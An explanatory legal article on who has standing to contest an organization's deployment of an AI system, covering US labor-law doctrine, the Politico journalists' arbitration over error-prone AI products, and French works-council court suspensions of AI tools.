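# Who has legal standing to contest an organization's decision to deploy an AI system

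## What it takes to contest a deployment decision

An organization's managers usually decide whether to deploy an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Deployment here means putting the system into use, inside the organization or for its customers, and includes pilots with real users. Other people may object, but an objection has legal force only where some body of law gives them a right to make it. Labor law gives such rights to unions, procurement law to competing suppliers, and company law to shareholders, and these rights differ greatly in strength.

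Suppose a US hospital owned by a listed company adopts an AI triage tool, which ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor. Five people object. A nurse thinks the tool misses sick patients and will put colleagues out of work. A patient waited four hours and got worse because the tool ranked her low. A rival supplier sells a tool it considers safer. A shareholder expects lawsuits. A neighbor who has never been inside the hospital thinks software should have no part in deciding who sees a doctor first.

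### Four questions about one objection

Lawyers separate four questions that other people tend to confuse. The first is whether the person has standing, the entitlement to bring a particular complaint before a court or other body, which depends on who they are and what they stand to lose. The second is whether there is a cause of action, a legal rule that lets this kind of complainant sue over this kind of wrong. The third is which forum hears the complaint. It could be a court, an arbitrator (a private judge the parties agree on by contract), a labor board, a conciliation board that settles disputes between an employer and its staff, or a regulator. The fourth is what that forum can order.

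In *Davis v. Passman* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court explicitly separated the questions of right, cause of action and relief. Shirley Davis worked for a congressman, Otto Passman, who dismissed her and wrote that the job had to go to a man. The Court asked whether the Constitution protected her against this, whether she could enforce that protection in court, and whether money was a proper form of relief. It answered yes to all three, reversing an appeals court that had stopped at the second. The Court explained that whether someone has a cause of action is distinct from what relief they may get, and comes before it. Davis had also asked for her job back, but that relief was no longer available because Passman had lost his seat.

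A person can have a great deal at stake and still lack a cause of action. In 2018 the governor of South Carolina ordered the state to exclude abortion clinics from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. A patient and a provider, Planned Parenthood, sued, citing a provision of the Medicaid statute that lets patients use any qualified provider. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3 in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic*. The majority reasoned that the provision sets a condition on federal funding and does not give individual patients a right they can enforce in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High Court Rejects Private Challenges to Medicaid Provider Requirements* (2025), the ruling leaves enforcement mainly to the federal health secretary, who can withhold money from the state. A patient at a public hospital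 could meet the same obstacle if the only rule against the triage tool were a funding condition.

For the five objectors, the answers come out roughly like this:

| Objector | What they stand to lose | Possible cause of action | Forum | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Working conditions, perhaps a job | A clause in the union contract, or the employer's duty to bargain | An arbitrator, or the National Labor Relations Board | Compliance with the contract, bargaining, back pay |
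| Patient | Health | Negligence, if the ranking contributed to an injury | Usually a state court | Usually damages |
| Rival supplier | A sale | Normally none against a private buyer; procurement law against a public one | A court or procurement review body | A new or corrected tender |
| Shareholder | The value of the shares | The directors' breach of their duties to the company | A court, often where the company is incorporated | Damages, which go to the company |
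| Neighbor | Nothing beyond any citizen's concern | None | None as of right, though a regulator may read a complaint | Nothing at the neighbor's request |

The nurse's standing depends heavily on whether she has a union and what it has already negotiated, since the right to object is usually the union's. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI guardrails in a new contract (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars*, 2026). At Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx, the New York State Nurses Association blamed layoffs directly on an AI-powered tool (TechSpot, *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, 2026). A union with a contract clause can take a breach to an arbitrator. Without such a clause, it has to argue from general labor law, where the rule is that management decides.

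### Why management decides by default

Under that rule, known as management prerogative, business decisions belong to management unless law or contract provides otherwise. Four reasons usually support it. Owners put up the money and bear the loss if the venture fails, so they or the managers they appoint should decide. Managers know the business better than judges do. When one body decides, everyone knows whom to hold responsible. Firms would move slowly if they had to clear each change with everyone it affected.

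The fullest judicial defense in US labor law of management's freedom to act without bargaining is *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981). A cleaning company that was losing money on its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home ended the contract and gave about 35 workers three days' notice. Their newly elected union asked for a delay to negotiate, and the company refused. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects of ending the contract, such as severance pay ("effects bargaining"), but not over the decision itself ("decision bargaining"). For decisions that eliminate jobs, Justice Blackmun wrote, a duty to bargain over the decision should exist only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business. He reasoned that management may need "speed, flexibility, and secrecy", and needs to know in advance when it can act without later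 being found in violation of labor law. The Court also worried that a duty to bargain would give unions "a powerful tool for achieving delay".

The decision does not settle what happens with AI, because the Court expressly left automation to be judged on the facts of each case. It also distinguished an earlier ruling, *Fibreboard* (1964), in which a manufacturer had replaced its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers who did the same work in the same plant. That employer had to bargain because the basic operation had not changed and the aim was to cut labor costs, which unions and employers routinely negotiate. A hospital that replaces its triage nurses' work with software, for the same patients in the same building, looks a good deal like the *Fibreboard* employer, while a hospital that closes its emergency department looks more like the cleaning company.

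All four reasons for the default weaken when the risk falls on people outside the firm. A patient whom the tool ranks wrongly can die, though she had no part in the choice, while shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. Deciding quickly helps only if the decision is good. Managers know the budget, but the staff who use a system may know more about how it fails. The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) reports that call center nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider, complained that surveillance tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety.

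Accountability is the weakest of these reasons in practice. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) examined 43 real disputes over AI systems and found that organizations often responded to complaints by shifting responsibility elsewhere. Air Canada argued that its customer service chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The insurer UnitedHealth said its algorithm only advised the people who made the decisions. A hospital could make the same argument about a triage tool, and the nurse who followed it would then be blamed.

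Defenders of the default can reasonably reply that courts can make the hospital pay for injuries, regulators can set standards, and a hospital that expects to pay will take care in advance. A veto for everyone with something at stake would stop good tools along with bad ones, and that would harm patients too. The disagreement comes down to how well liability works after the event. The default looks defensible where an injured person can trace the harm and money can repair it, because managers then have reason to weigh the risk. But liability puts almost no pressure on managers when a tool adds a little delay to thousands of visits and no patient can prove that it harmed her, so the case for a say in advance is much stronger there.

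### Notice, delay, condition, veto

Having a say before an AI system is deployed can mean any of four powers. Notice is the power to be told about the deployment. Delay is the power to postpone it, for instance until talks end or a judge has reviewed it. Condition is the power to attach terms, such as a rule that a nurse can always override the system's ranking. Veto is the power to block the deployment.

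Most objectors with any power have one of the weaker ones. A US employer with a duty to bargain must meet the union, hand over the information it needs and consider its proposals in good faith, but need not agree to anything. If talks reach a deadlock, the employer can go ahead, though the union may strike, so the duty amounts to notice plus some delay. Unions can negotiate for more, but the U.S. Supreme Court noted in 1981 that contracts seldom gave them a share in decisions about the scope of the business, while clauses on notice and on effects were more common. In France and Germany, works councils elected by a workplace's employees hold some of these powers by statute.

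In practice, the power to delay a deployment or attach conditions to it can have the same effect as a veto. A year's delay can end a pilot whose budget runs out. A condition that a nurse must check every ranking may wipe out the saving that justified the purchase, and the hospital may then drop the tool. Notice alone is weak, but the other powers depend on it, because nobody can ask a court to halt a system they have never heard of.

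### Before the deployment and after it

Someone who contests a deployment beforehand asks a court or other forum to prevent it. In court, this usually means seeking an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something. A preliminary injunction applies until the judge decides the case. A claim for damages, by contrast, seeks money for harm that has already happened. It doesn't require the organization to stop using the system, though the organization may choose to switch it off rather than pay.

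Pi and colleagues found that individuals mostly acted after suffering a loss, whereas unions and professional groups often acted before any harm had occurred. This fits the law, since a union's rights typically depend on a change in working conditions and a patient's on an injury. The researchers drew their cases from incident records, academic studies and press coverage, so disputes that the parties settled in private are missing.

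Even after a court win, a remedy can take years. In Idaho, people on Medicaid challenged a formula that the state used to set their care budgets. The state called the formula a trade secret, so they argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. They won a court-ordered replacement in 2017, but fourteen years into the dispute the state had still not fully put it in place. British students, by contrast, needed less than a year to get rid of an exam-grading algorithm in 2020. The harm to them was obvious, they knew who had caused it, and an alternative was available.

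Someone who has already been harmed may still lack standing to seek an order governing future conduct. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had injured with a chokehold during a traffic stop sought an injunction against the practice. The Supreme Court held that he lacked standing to seek it because he could not show that officers were likely to choke him again. Similarly, the patient who waited four hours could sue for her injury and still lack standing to ask a federal judge to order the tool switched off. Someone who visits the same emergency department every month for a chronic illness would have a stronger argument.

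### The federal test for standing

*Lyons* applied a rule that the U.S. Supreme Court later set out in its standard form in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Constitution confines federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies", and the Court derives three requirements from those words. The plaintiff must have suffered an injury that is concrete, personal to them, and either actual or imminent. The injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct and not to the independent choice of someone outside the case. It must also be likely, not merely speculative, that a ruling in the plaintiff's favor would redress the injury. The plaintiff carries the burden on all three, and that burden grows as the case proceeds, from general allegations at the start to sworn evidence of specific facts and finally to proof at trial.

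The facts show how strictly the Court can read the first requirement. Conservation groups objected to a rule exempting US agencies from consulting on endangered species when they funded projects abroad. One member testified that she had visited Egypt and hoped to return and see the Nile crocodile. Another had been to Sri Lanka and meant to go back to look for elephants and leopards, but had no plans and could not say when. The Court held that such "some day" intentions were not enough. The neighbor who might one day need the emergency department is in the same position.

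Congress had also let any person sue under the Endangered Species Act, but the Court held that this could not make up for the missing injury. A legislature can therefore create a cause of action, but it cannot give standing in federal court to someone the conduct has not harmed. Suing a regulator for allowing the triage tool onto the market would be even harder. The Court wrote that standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish when the government's action is aimed at someone else, because the harm then depends on what that other party, here the hospital, chooses to do.

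The test binds only federal courts. State courts set their own standing rules, and an arbitrator's authority comes from the contract. In England, people can challenge decisions of public bodies through judicial review, which requires only a "sufficient interest" in the matter under section 31(3) of the Senior Courts Act 1981. Bell (2024) explains in *The Resurgence of Standing in Judicial Review* that judges generally read this phrase liberally and do not equate it with a legal right or a financial stake. The neighbor might therefore get a hearing against a public hospital in England, although Bell also finds that public authorities now seem to contest standing more often than before.

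### The ten cases

In each of the ten real disputes below, someone tried to stop, delay or attach conditions to a deployment. A different body of law, or a different country's version of one, determined who could object in each case. The disputes come mainly from the United States, with others from France, Germany and the United Kingdom. They are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often objectors win. One, the shareholder suit over Boeing's 737 MAX, concerns conventional flight-control software, but it is included because the directors' duties at issue would apply equally to an AI product. The simplest source of a right to object is a promise the employer has already made in a contract, and the union at Politico, a news publisher, had one.

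## A union with an AI clause: the Politico arbitration

Politico, owned by the German media company Axel Springer, covers government and politics for a general audience and sells a subscription service, Politico Pro, to policy professionals. In 2021 its US journalists and those of E&E News, Politico's energy and environment title, formed a union called the PEN Guild. The PEN Guild belongs to a larger local, the Washington-Baltimore News Guild, which signs the contract and can take disputes to arbitration. The union and the company took 20 months to agree on a first contract, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*.

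### What the contract gave the journalists

The Washington-Baltimore News Guild (2024) has published the contract, which runs from February 1, 2024 to January 31, 2027. In the first sentence of the contract's article on AI, the union concedes the main point, that Politico "may adopt new AI technology". In return, the journalists got a procedure, some protection for people who lose their jobs, and a rule about how Politico may use AI in reporting.

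Politico must give the Guild at least 60 calendar days' notice of new AI technology that will "materially and substantively impact" the journalists' job duties, or that may lead to layoffs. If the Guild asks, Politico must bargain in good faith during those 60 days, but only over the effects. If layoffs are possible, it must also consider the Guild's alternatives. If the period ends without agreement, Politico may put its final proposal into effect. The fixed period also benefits Politico, because under general labor law it would have to wait for a deadlock, which the Guild could delay by making new proposals.

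Politico promised no AI layoffs for the first 15 months, which ended in April 2025. It also promised to seek any later AI-related cuts through attrition, leaving posts empty when people left. Anyone it does lay off because of AI gets ten weeks' severance on top of the usual amount. A journalist with five years' service would get 20 weeks' pay and a place on a preferential rehiring list for nine months.

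When Politico or its employees use AI to assist their newsgathering, "such as the collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information", the use must comply with Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and involve human oversight. Waiting 60 days does not release Politico from this rule, so the Guild can hold it to these conditions, while the rest of the article gives the Guild only notice and a short delay.

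Elsewhere, the contract gives Politico "sole discretion" over editorial matters and bars the Guild from taking Politico's use of its management rights to arbitration. But Politico may introduce new technology only in ways consistent with the contract's AI provisions, and this limit allowed the Guild to bring its case. The Guild had also promised not to strike while the contract lasted, so arbitration was its main way to contest Politico's use of AI.

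### Two products and no notice

In August 2024, six months into the contract, Politico put AI-generated live summaries of the Democratic National Convention on its homepage, and it did the same for the vice presidential debate that fall. One summary contained the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and credited political actions to the wrong people, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025). The union also complained that Politico removed errors quietly instead of following its usual correction procedure.

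The second product, Capitol AI Report-Builder, went live in March 2025. Politico developed it with CapitolAI to write reports from Politico's archive on narrow policy subjects requested by Politico Pro subscribers. The union's examples of its mistakes include reports that treated *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling the U.S. Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as current law, and reports that attributed invented lobbying causes to groups that do not exist.

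In August 2024, the Guild filed its first grievances, which are formal complaints that Politico had broken the contract. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) describes these filings as covering both products, but Report-Builder did not launch until seven months later, so the Guild presumably widened its complaint after filing.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
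|---|---|---|
| The Guild files its first grievances | August 2024 | |
| Hearing before the arbitrator | July 11, 2025 | About 11 months |
| Award | November 26, 2025 | 138 days, or four and a half months |
| Politico agrees to shut down both products | Around May 2026 | About six months |

The dispute took about 21 months, roughly as long as the negotiations for the contract. The grievance procedure accounts for little of that time. If both sides keep to its deadlines, they meet, exchange written positions and choose an arbitrator within 70 business days, or 14 weeks, of a union-wide grievance. But the contract sets no deadline for the hearing or the award.

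### Politico's defense

Politico's side of the case is known mainly through a hearing transcript obtained by Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism. *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) reports that management regarded both tools as experiments to which its normal editorial standards did not apply. When asked about some of Report-Builder's faulty output, Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, said he would not publish it as articles because the information did "not reflect reality". But he argued that the tool sat "outside the newsroom", since product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review what it wrote. MediaPost's *AI Fail* quotes him making the same point: "it's not an article".

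The argument has some force. Many publishers sell databases and research services that reporters never check, and the Guild's contract covers only editorial staff. A tool that rearranges published articles also works after the newsgathering is over. Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn’t Be Held To Any Sort Of Human* called the reasoning incoherent and saw it as an attempt to get around the word "newsgathering". That is too harsh on the wording, which leaves room for dispute. But the contract's examples of newsgathering include organizing information, which Report-Builder did. Politico also put its own brand on the reports, which cited its journalists' work. Part of the defense was circular, because management excused the missing editorial review by saying that editors did not review the tool's output.

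MediaPost describes LETO, apparently the tool behind the homepage summaries, as subject to editorial control but so fast that editors could barely keep up. If so, Politico could claim some human oversight, but the arbitrator did not accept that.

### The award and the shutdown

Most of what the public knows about the award comes from the winning side. NewsGuild reports in *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) that the arbitrator found a breach of contract over both products. Politico had not given the notice or the chance to bargain that the contract required. It had posted the live summaries in the most prominent part of its homepage without human editing and had not corrected their errors. Report-Builder had produced 500-word reports, with headlines and citations, that no editor reviewed and that contained "glaring errors". The arbitrator wrote that AI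 easily beats human work if the goal is speed at the expense of accuracy, but that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match human work if accuracy and accountability are the baseline.

The finding on notice for Report-Builder may matter most for other unions. Politico owed notice only if the tool would materially change the journalists' duties or might cost jobs, yet no journalist worked on the tool. Amos Laor, the local's general counsel, connects the tool to their duties by arguing that journalists' integrity affects their reputation, their relationship with readers and their ability to do their jobs. If the arbitrator reasoned the same way, a product can affect journalists' duties simply by drawing on their published work. It is hard to tell how far this point extends, because the union has publicized the arbitrator's conclusion more than his reasoning. The union calls the award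 a precedent, but it binds only the parties, and another arbitrator reading another contract can ignore it.

Politico did not contest the decision. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reproduces in full a statement in which chief executive Goli Sheikholeslami and editor-in-chief John Harris told staff that they respected the decision and would keep to the contract. They added that the media business was changing and that "we must adapt quickly". A court challenge would probably have failed, because since 1960 the Supreme Court has told judges to uphold an arbitrator's award so long as it draws on the contract, even if they would have read the contract differently.

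After the award, the Guild and Politico met repeatedly to negotiate the remedy, and in 2026 Politico agreed to close Report-Builder and not to bring back the live summaries. This gave the Guild more than the contract promised. If Politico had given 60 days' notice at the start, it could have launched both products over the Guild's objection, as long as a person oversaw any use the newsgathering rule covered. The arbitrator could not add to the contract's terms, so he could readily have ordered notice, bargaining and oversight, but a permanent ban would have been hard to justify. Politico presumably gave up the products because its other options were unattractive. Having an editor check every report would remove much of the advantage of a tool that writes them on demand.

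The contract did not stop Politico from offering Report-Builder during the case. Subscribers could use it for about 14 months, including roughly six months after the arbitrator ruled against it. A union can ask a federal court to pause a change until an arbitrator decides, but the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 sharply limits injunctions in labor disputes. Judges grant these requests mainly when the arbitrator's decision would otherwise come too late to matter.

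### The duty to bargain without a clause

A private-sector union with no AI clause must rely on the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) of 1935, the federal law that requires employers to bargain with unions. The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, enforces it. The NLRA doesn't cover state and local government employees, who depend on state statutes like New York's.

The Act requires bargaining over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". In *NLRB v. Wooster Division of Borg-Warner* (1958), the Supreme Court distinguished these mandatory subjects from permissive ones. A newspaper's pay rates for editing AI-written copy are a mandatory subject, while its choice of topics to cover is normally permissive. The union may raise a permissive subject, but management can decline to discuss it, and the union may not hold up an agreement over it. In *NLRB v. Katz*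 (1962), the Court held that an employer that changes a mandatory subject without bargaining breaks the law even if it acts in good faith.

The effects of an AI rollout on employees are almost always a mandatory subject of bargaining. The decision to roll it out may not be, and a duty to bargain over the decision is worth much more to a union. The Supreme Court has required effects bargaining to happen "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time", but by then the employer has made its decision and the union has little bargaining power. An employer that skips effects bargaining usually owes the affected workers limited back pay, with a minimum of two weeks' wages. The remedy for skipping decision bargaining can be much larger. In *Fibreboard*, the 1964 case about contracted-out maintenance work, the Board ordered the company to restart its maintenance operation and take the workers back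 with back pay, and the Supreme Court upheld the order.

After *First National Maintenance* narrowed the duty to bargain over decisions in 1981, the Board tried to state a general test in *Otis Elevator* (1984). Otis had moved research and development work from New Jersey to a newer center in Connecticut because its technology was out of date and it was running duplicate operations. The Board held that Otis did not have to bargain over the move. Under the lead opinion's test, an employer must bargain over decisions that turn on labor costs, but not over those that turn on a change in the nature or direction of the business. The test singles out labor costs because a union can offer lower wages or more flexible hours, but it has nothing comparable to offer an employer whose laboratory is obsolete.

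Employers can also cite Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence in *Fibreboard*, which said the ruling should not create a duty to bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control". One of his examples was investment in labor-saving machinery, a description that fits AI well. But only two other justices joined his opinion, and *First National Maintenance* left the question of automation open.

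A union that relies on the NLRA also gives up control of its case. Anyone may file a charge with the Board, so standing is rarely an obstacle. But only the Board's General Counsel, a presidential appointee, decides whether to prosecute, and courts do not review a refusal. The Politico journalists avoided this problem because their union could demand arbitration itself.

### Two rollouts under the labor-cost test

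Suppose a publisher employs ten copy editors at $63,000 each, the minimum salary in Politico's 2024 contract. It replaces them all with AI software that edits the same articles for the same website, saving $630,000 a year in salaries. The business has not changed direction, and the publisher acted to cut labor costs, so the union has a strong claim to bargain over the decision itself.

Older automation cases support that claim. Before 1981 the Board twice held that printing businesses had to bargain before replacing union workers with machines, because the nature of the work stayed the same. In *Regal Cinemas v. NLRB* (2003), a theater chain argued that new technology had made its projectionists unnecessary. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., noted that the chain had installed the technology years before dismissing them, and concluded that it had acted to save on labor.

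The publisher's best reply draws on *Dubuque Packing*, a 1991 Board decision about a meatpacker that had moved work to another plant. Under that decision, an employer that relocates work can avoid the duty to bargain by showing that the union could not have offered enough to change its mind. The Board designed this defense for relocations and has not decided whether it applies to AI. If it does, the duty weakens as the software gets cheaper, because ten editors could not accept a wage cut large enough to match the software's price. Unions would then lose their right to bargain in the cases where AI threatens the most jobs.

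The second rollout is a product like Report-Builder, which writes reports on request for subscribers. Journalists did not write reports on request before, and the launch eliminates no jobs. The publisher is selling something new, so under *Otis Elevator* it can go ahead without bargaining over the decision. It must still bargain over any effects on working conditions, but there may be few. Without its AI clause, the PEN Guild would probably have lost its challenge to Report-Builder, which it eventually got shut down.

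Politico's live summaries fall between these two examples. Journalists have always covered debates live, so the work was not new, but management may have wanted speed more than savings. Employers often have several motives for a rollout, and a union can seldom tell which ones led to the decision. Some commentators therefore propose a simpler test based on cause, under which an employer would presumptively have to bargain if introducing AI leads directly to layoffs. However, an employer could avoid that test by cutting staff through attrition, and Politico promised in its contract to seek AI-related reductions that way.

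### The Darth Vader charge

In May 2025 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board over an AI-driven Darth Vader in the video game *Fortnite*. The character could hold spoken conversations with players in the voice of James Earl Jones, the actor who made it famous and who had died the year before. Jones's estate had agreed to the use, and SAG-AFTRA did not dispute its right to do so. The union alleged that Llama Productions, which employed the game's performers under a union contract, had violated its duty to bargain by replacing their work with AI without notifying the union or negotiating.

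Other actors had imitated Jones's Vader in earlier video games, so the union could call this the same work. The company could answer that no actor can talk live with millions of players at once, which makes the character a new product. Both descriptions are accurate, and existing precedents do not settle which should prevail.

By early 2026 the charge had not led to a Board ruling on the question. The Board had lacked a quorum to decide cases for most of 2025, and some unions had begun to withdraw novel cases because they expected new appointees to rule against them. SAG-AFTRA made more progress through bargaining. Its members went on strike against major video game companies in July 2024, and in July 2025 they ratified a contract that requires consent and disclosure when a company uses AI to replicate a performer.

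### How a union can sign the duty away

Even where the NLRA requires bargaining, a union may already have given up its right to bargain. Most employers want a management-rights clause, which lists decisions they may make alone while the contract lasts, and the dispute is usually about how specific the list must be. In 2019, in *MV Transportation*, the Board adopted the "contract coverage" standard, which lets an employer act alone if its action falls within the general scope of what the contract allows. The Board reversed itself in December 2024 in *Endurance Environmental Solutions*, a case about a waste company that had put security cameras on its trucks without bargaining. As Placeres reported for the labor law blog OnLabor, the Board returned to an older standard, under which an employer may act alone only on subjects where the union has clearly and unmistakably waived its right to bargain.

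The choice of standard could decide many AI disputes. Suppose a hospital's contract with its nurses lets management "change methods and equipment". Under contract coverage, the hospital could probably introduce an AI triage tool without bargaining, since software is equipment. Under *Endurance*, the union could object that it never knowingly gave up its right to bargain over software that ranks patients.

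That protection may not last. On August 26, 2026, the Board's General Counsel, Crystal Carey, issued a memorandum listing precedents she wants the Board to overturn, including *Endurance*. CDF Labor Law's *GC Carey Issues Much-Anticipated NLRB Guidance* (2026) notes that such a memorandum sets out only what she will argue, since she cannot change the Board's law. The Board by custom needs three votes to reverse a precedent. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026), a new appointment on August 17 set the stage for such reversals, though the Board might narrow *Endurance* instead of restoring the 2019 rule. *Endurance* was still binding in September 2026.

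A company that loses before the Board can appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which has long used the contract coverage standard, a way of reading contracts that is more favorable to employers. A union that wins under *Endurance* may therefore lose on appeal.

At Politico, the choice of waiver standard would have made little difference. The management-rights article reserves the right "to introduce and adopt new methods of content creation" and to change existing technologies, which is specific enough, or nearly so, to count as a waiver under either standard. Without the separate article on AI, the Guild would probably have given up its right to bargain over AI entirely. The AI article restored part of that right, but it also established that Politico may adopt AI, which ruled out any *Fibreboard* argument over the decision. In exchange, the Guild got rights that did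 not depend on who sat on the Board.

### Stronger clauses and weaker ones

Other unions have bargained for different terms. At FT Specialist, a division of the Financial Times, the company must discuss new technology in advance, and the union can bargain over its effects, according to NYC Central Labor Council's *WGA East Members at FT Specialist Ratify First Union Contract*. That is close to Politico's procedure, but the contract language quoted there contains no fixed notice period. Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, PC Mag and Lifehacker, signed a 2024 agreement with their union that bars layoffs and base pay cuts resulting from generative AI, Nieman Lab reported. A journalist worried about being replaced would prefer that to Politico's extra severance, but it would not by itself prevent the company from publishing unedited AI text if nobody lost a job or base pay as a result.

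The Culinary Union, which represents hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas, won a broader right. Its contract requires employers to bargain in good faith over any decision to introduce AI, and gives workers who lose their jobs to technology larger severance payments and benefits. The NLRA may or may not require bargaining over such decisions, but the contract does, though it doesn't give the union a veto.

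The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, does have something like a veto. Its current contract prohibits fully automated equipment, though port operators can still use machinery that people help run. The union won these terms after a three-day strike in October 2024 that closed ports from Maine to Texas. Few unions can cause that much disruption in three days, and journalists can't, because readers can get the same news elsewhere within minutes.

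A ban of this kind may also raise costs for shippers and consumers if it makes ports less efficient. Neither group took part in negotiating the contract.

### Whether readers gained anything

Politico's readers benefited from the award. They no longer get unedited summaries on the homepage, and subscribers can no longer order a report that misstates abortion law. But the award gave them no rights. The contract defines a grievance as a dispute between the company and the Guild, so a subscriber who relied on a false report could not have filed one. Readers probably could not enforce the contract in court either, because a court would be unlikely to find that it was meant to benefit them. Even a Politico journalist could not have taken the case to arbitration alone, because only the Guild can demand it.

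Readers therefore depend on the Guild's interests matching their own. Those interests mostly match on accuracy, since a journalist's reputation suffers when an AI report full of errors cites her articles. They diverge when an AI product is accurate but threatens jobs, or when management offers a pay rise in return for a looser rule on oversight. The Guild's legal duty is to its members, and it could accept that offer without consulting readers.

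The protection may also be short-lived. The Guild's right to arbitrate new disputes ends with the contract on January 31, 2027, unless the parties extend or replace it. Politico's management rights continue after that date because the contract expressly preserves them. Federal law requires an employer to keep many existing terms in place while it negotiates a new contract, but in *Litton Financial Printing v. NLRB* (1991) the Supreme Court held that the duty to arbitrate is generally not one of them. If Politico breached the AI article in February 2027, the Guild might have to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board instead of going to arbitration.

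Politico is also testing a service that lets subscribers use its energy reporting inside AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. A small group of subscribers is trying it until early 2027, around the time the contract expires. Another company's assistant writes the answers, so Politico could argue more plausibly than it did with Report-Builder that its journalists' duties are unaffected. A subscriber could still receive a confident but wrong account of a Politico article, and no editor would have seen that account. French employees have a stronger basis for objecting to new technology, because their works councils have a statutory right to be consulted that does not expire with a contract.

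## French works councils: court orders suspending AI tools

In a French company with at least 50 employees, management must consult the works council (*comité social et économique*, or CSE), which the employer chairs, before it introduces new technology. The council's opinion does not bind the employer, but since February 2025 French judges have repeatedly ordered companies to switch off AI tools, or to hold back new ones, until they have consulted it.

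### What the Labor Code requires

Article L. 2312-8 of the Labor Code lists the subjects on which management must inform and consult the council, including, in one item, "the introduction of new technologies" and any important change to health, safety or working conditions. Article L. 2312-14 requires consultation before the employer decides. The council is also entitled to precise written information, enough time to study it and a reasoned reply to its comments. Consultation must also cover environmental effects, and *Consultation du CSE sur l'IA* (Despax, 2026) advises councils to raise them when management denies that an AI tool counts as new technology.

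Unless a company agreement sets other limits, the council has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. If the council misses the deadline, the law treats its opinion as negative, so it cannot hold up a project by refusing to answer. A council that lacks documents can ask a judge to order their release, but the request does not in itself extend the deadline.

For new technology, the employer normally pays 80 percent of the expert's fee and the council pays the rest. An employer who thinks the expert unnecessary can go to court, but this usually pauses the consultation period until the judgment, so a company in a hurry has a reason to accept the expert. A council can also lose its expert by appointing one too early. This happened to the council of the digital media company Konbini in the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt du 8 juillet 2026* (2026), a decision of France's highest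 court for labor disputes. Konbini planned to dismiss nine people, eight of them journalists. The council called this an important change to working conditions, but the judges found that the company had not yet planned how the newsroom would work afterwards.

The council's opinion is not binding, but it can delay a rollout because the company cannot put a project into effect while the consultation is open, according to a note for employers on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles. With an expert, the delay lasts about as long as the 60 days in Politico's contract, but French councils have a faster way to enforce it. They can bring interim proceedings, in which a judge may take the steps necessary to end an obvious breach of a legal rule, even when the parties seriously dispute the law. The judge usually adds a penalty for each day the employer fails to comply. In November 2024 the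 Cour de cassation confirmed that a judge who finds that the employer did not consult the council can order a consultation and suspend the project in the meantime.

Councils have won most of the leading AI cases:

| Court and date | AI tools | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, February 14, 2025 | Several applications in a "pilot phase" | Suspension, €1,000 a day for violations |
| Créteil, July 15, 2025 | ChatGPT and an in-house editorial assistant | Suspension, €1,000 a day |
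| Paris, September 2, 2025 | New version of a human resources chatbot | Council loses |
| Paris, September 2, 2025 (same case) | Platform for generative AI tools | Suspension, €1,500 a day |
| Nanterre, January 29, 2026 | Two programs for recording employees' skills | Suspension, €500 a day |
| Paris, February 10, 2026 | Microsoft's Copilot 365 assistant | Council loses, and the judge cancels its expert |
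| Paris Court of Appeal, May 21, 2026 | ChatGPT and an in-house editorial assistant | Suspension |

### When a pilot counts as a deployment

The first of these cases began in January 2024, when a company told its council that it planned to introduce several AI applications. The council repeatedly asked for a consultation, and management answered that it only had to inform the council. The council sued in June, and management opened a consultation in September. But employees were already using the tools, so the council went back to court in November to ask for a suspension. *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*, by CMS, a law firm whose commentaries address employers, gives these dates.

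The company replied that it was only running tests. According to the US employment law firm Ogletree Deakins, however, it had made one program, Finovox, available to everyone who reported to the chief operating officer, and had trained the entire communications department in another, Synthesia. The Nanterre judge concluded from these facts that the pilot was a first stage of implementation, suspended the tools, and awarded the council €5,000 in damages.

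The company also argued that the two-month consultation had ended with a negative opinion, which left nothing to suspend. According to the labor law weekly Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), the judge rejected this because the consultation was still open on the day the council sued. The consultation had opened on September 26, and the council sued about a week before the two months ran out. A council that waits for management to finish its "test" before suing may be too late to get a suspension.

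French law allows companies to run genuine tests without consulting the works council. Semaine sociale Lamy traces the distinction between testing and deploying a system to a Paris ruling of January 2024, about a platform on which employees recorded how long they spent on each task so that the company could compare this with a standard time. The company described the platform as a temporary experiment. The judge held that a trial needs no consultation if it helps management decide whether to adopt a system, but that this company had already decided to adopt one, so the trial was a step in carrying out that decision.

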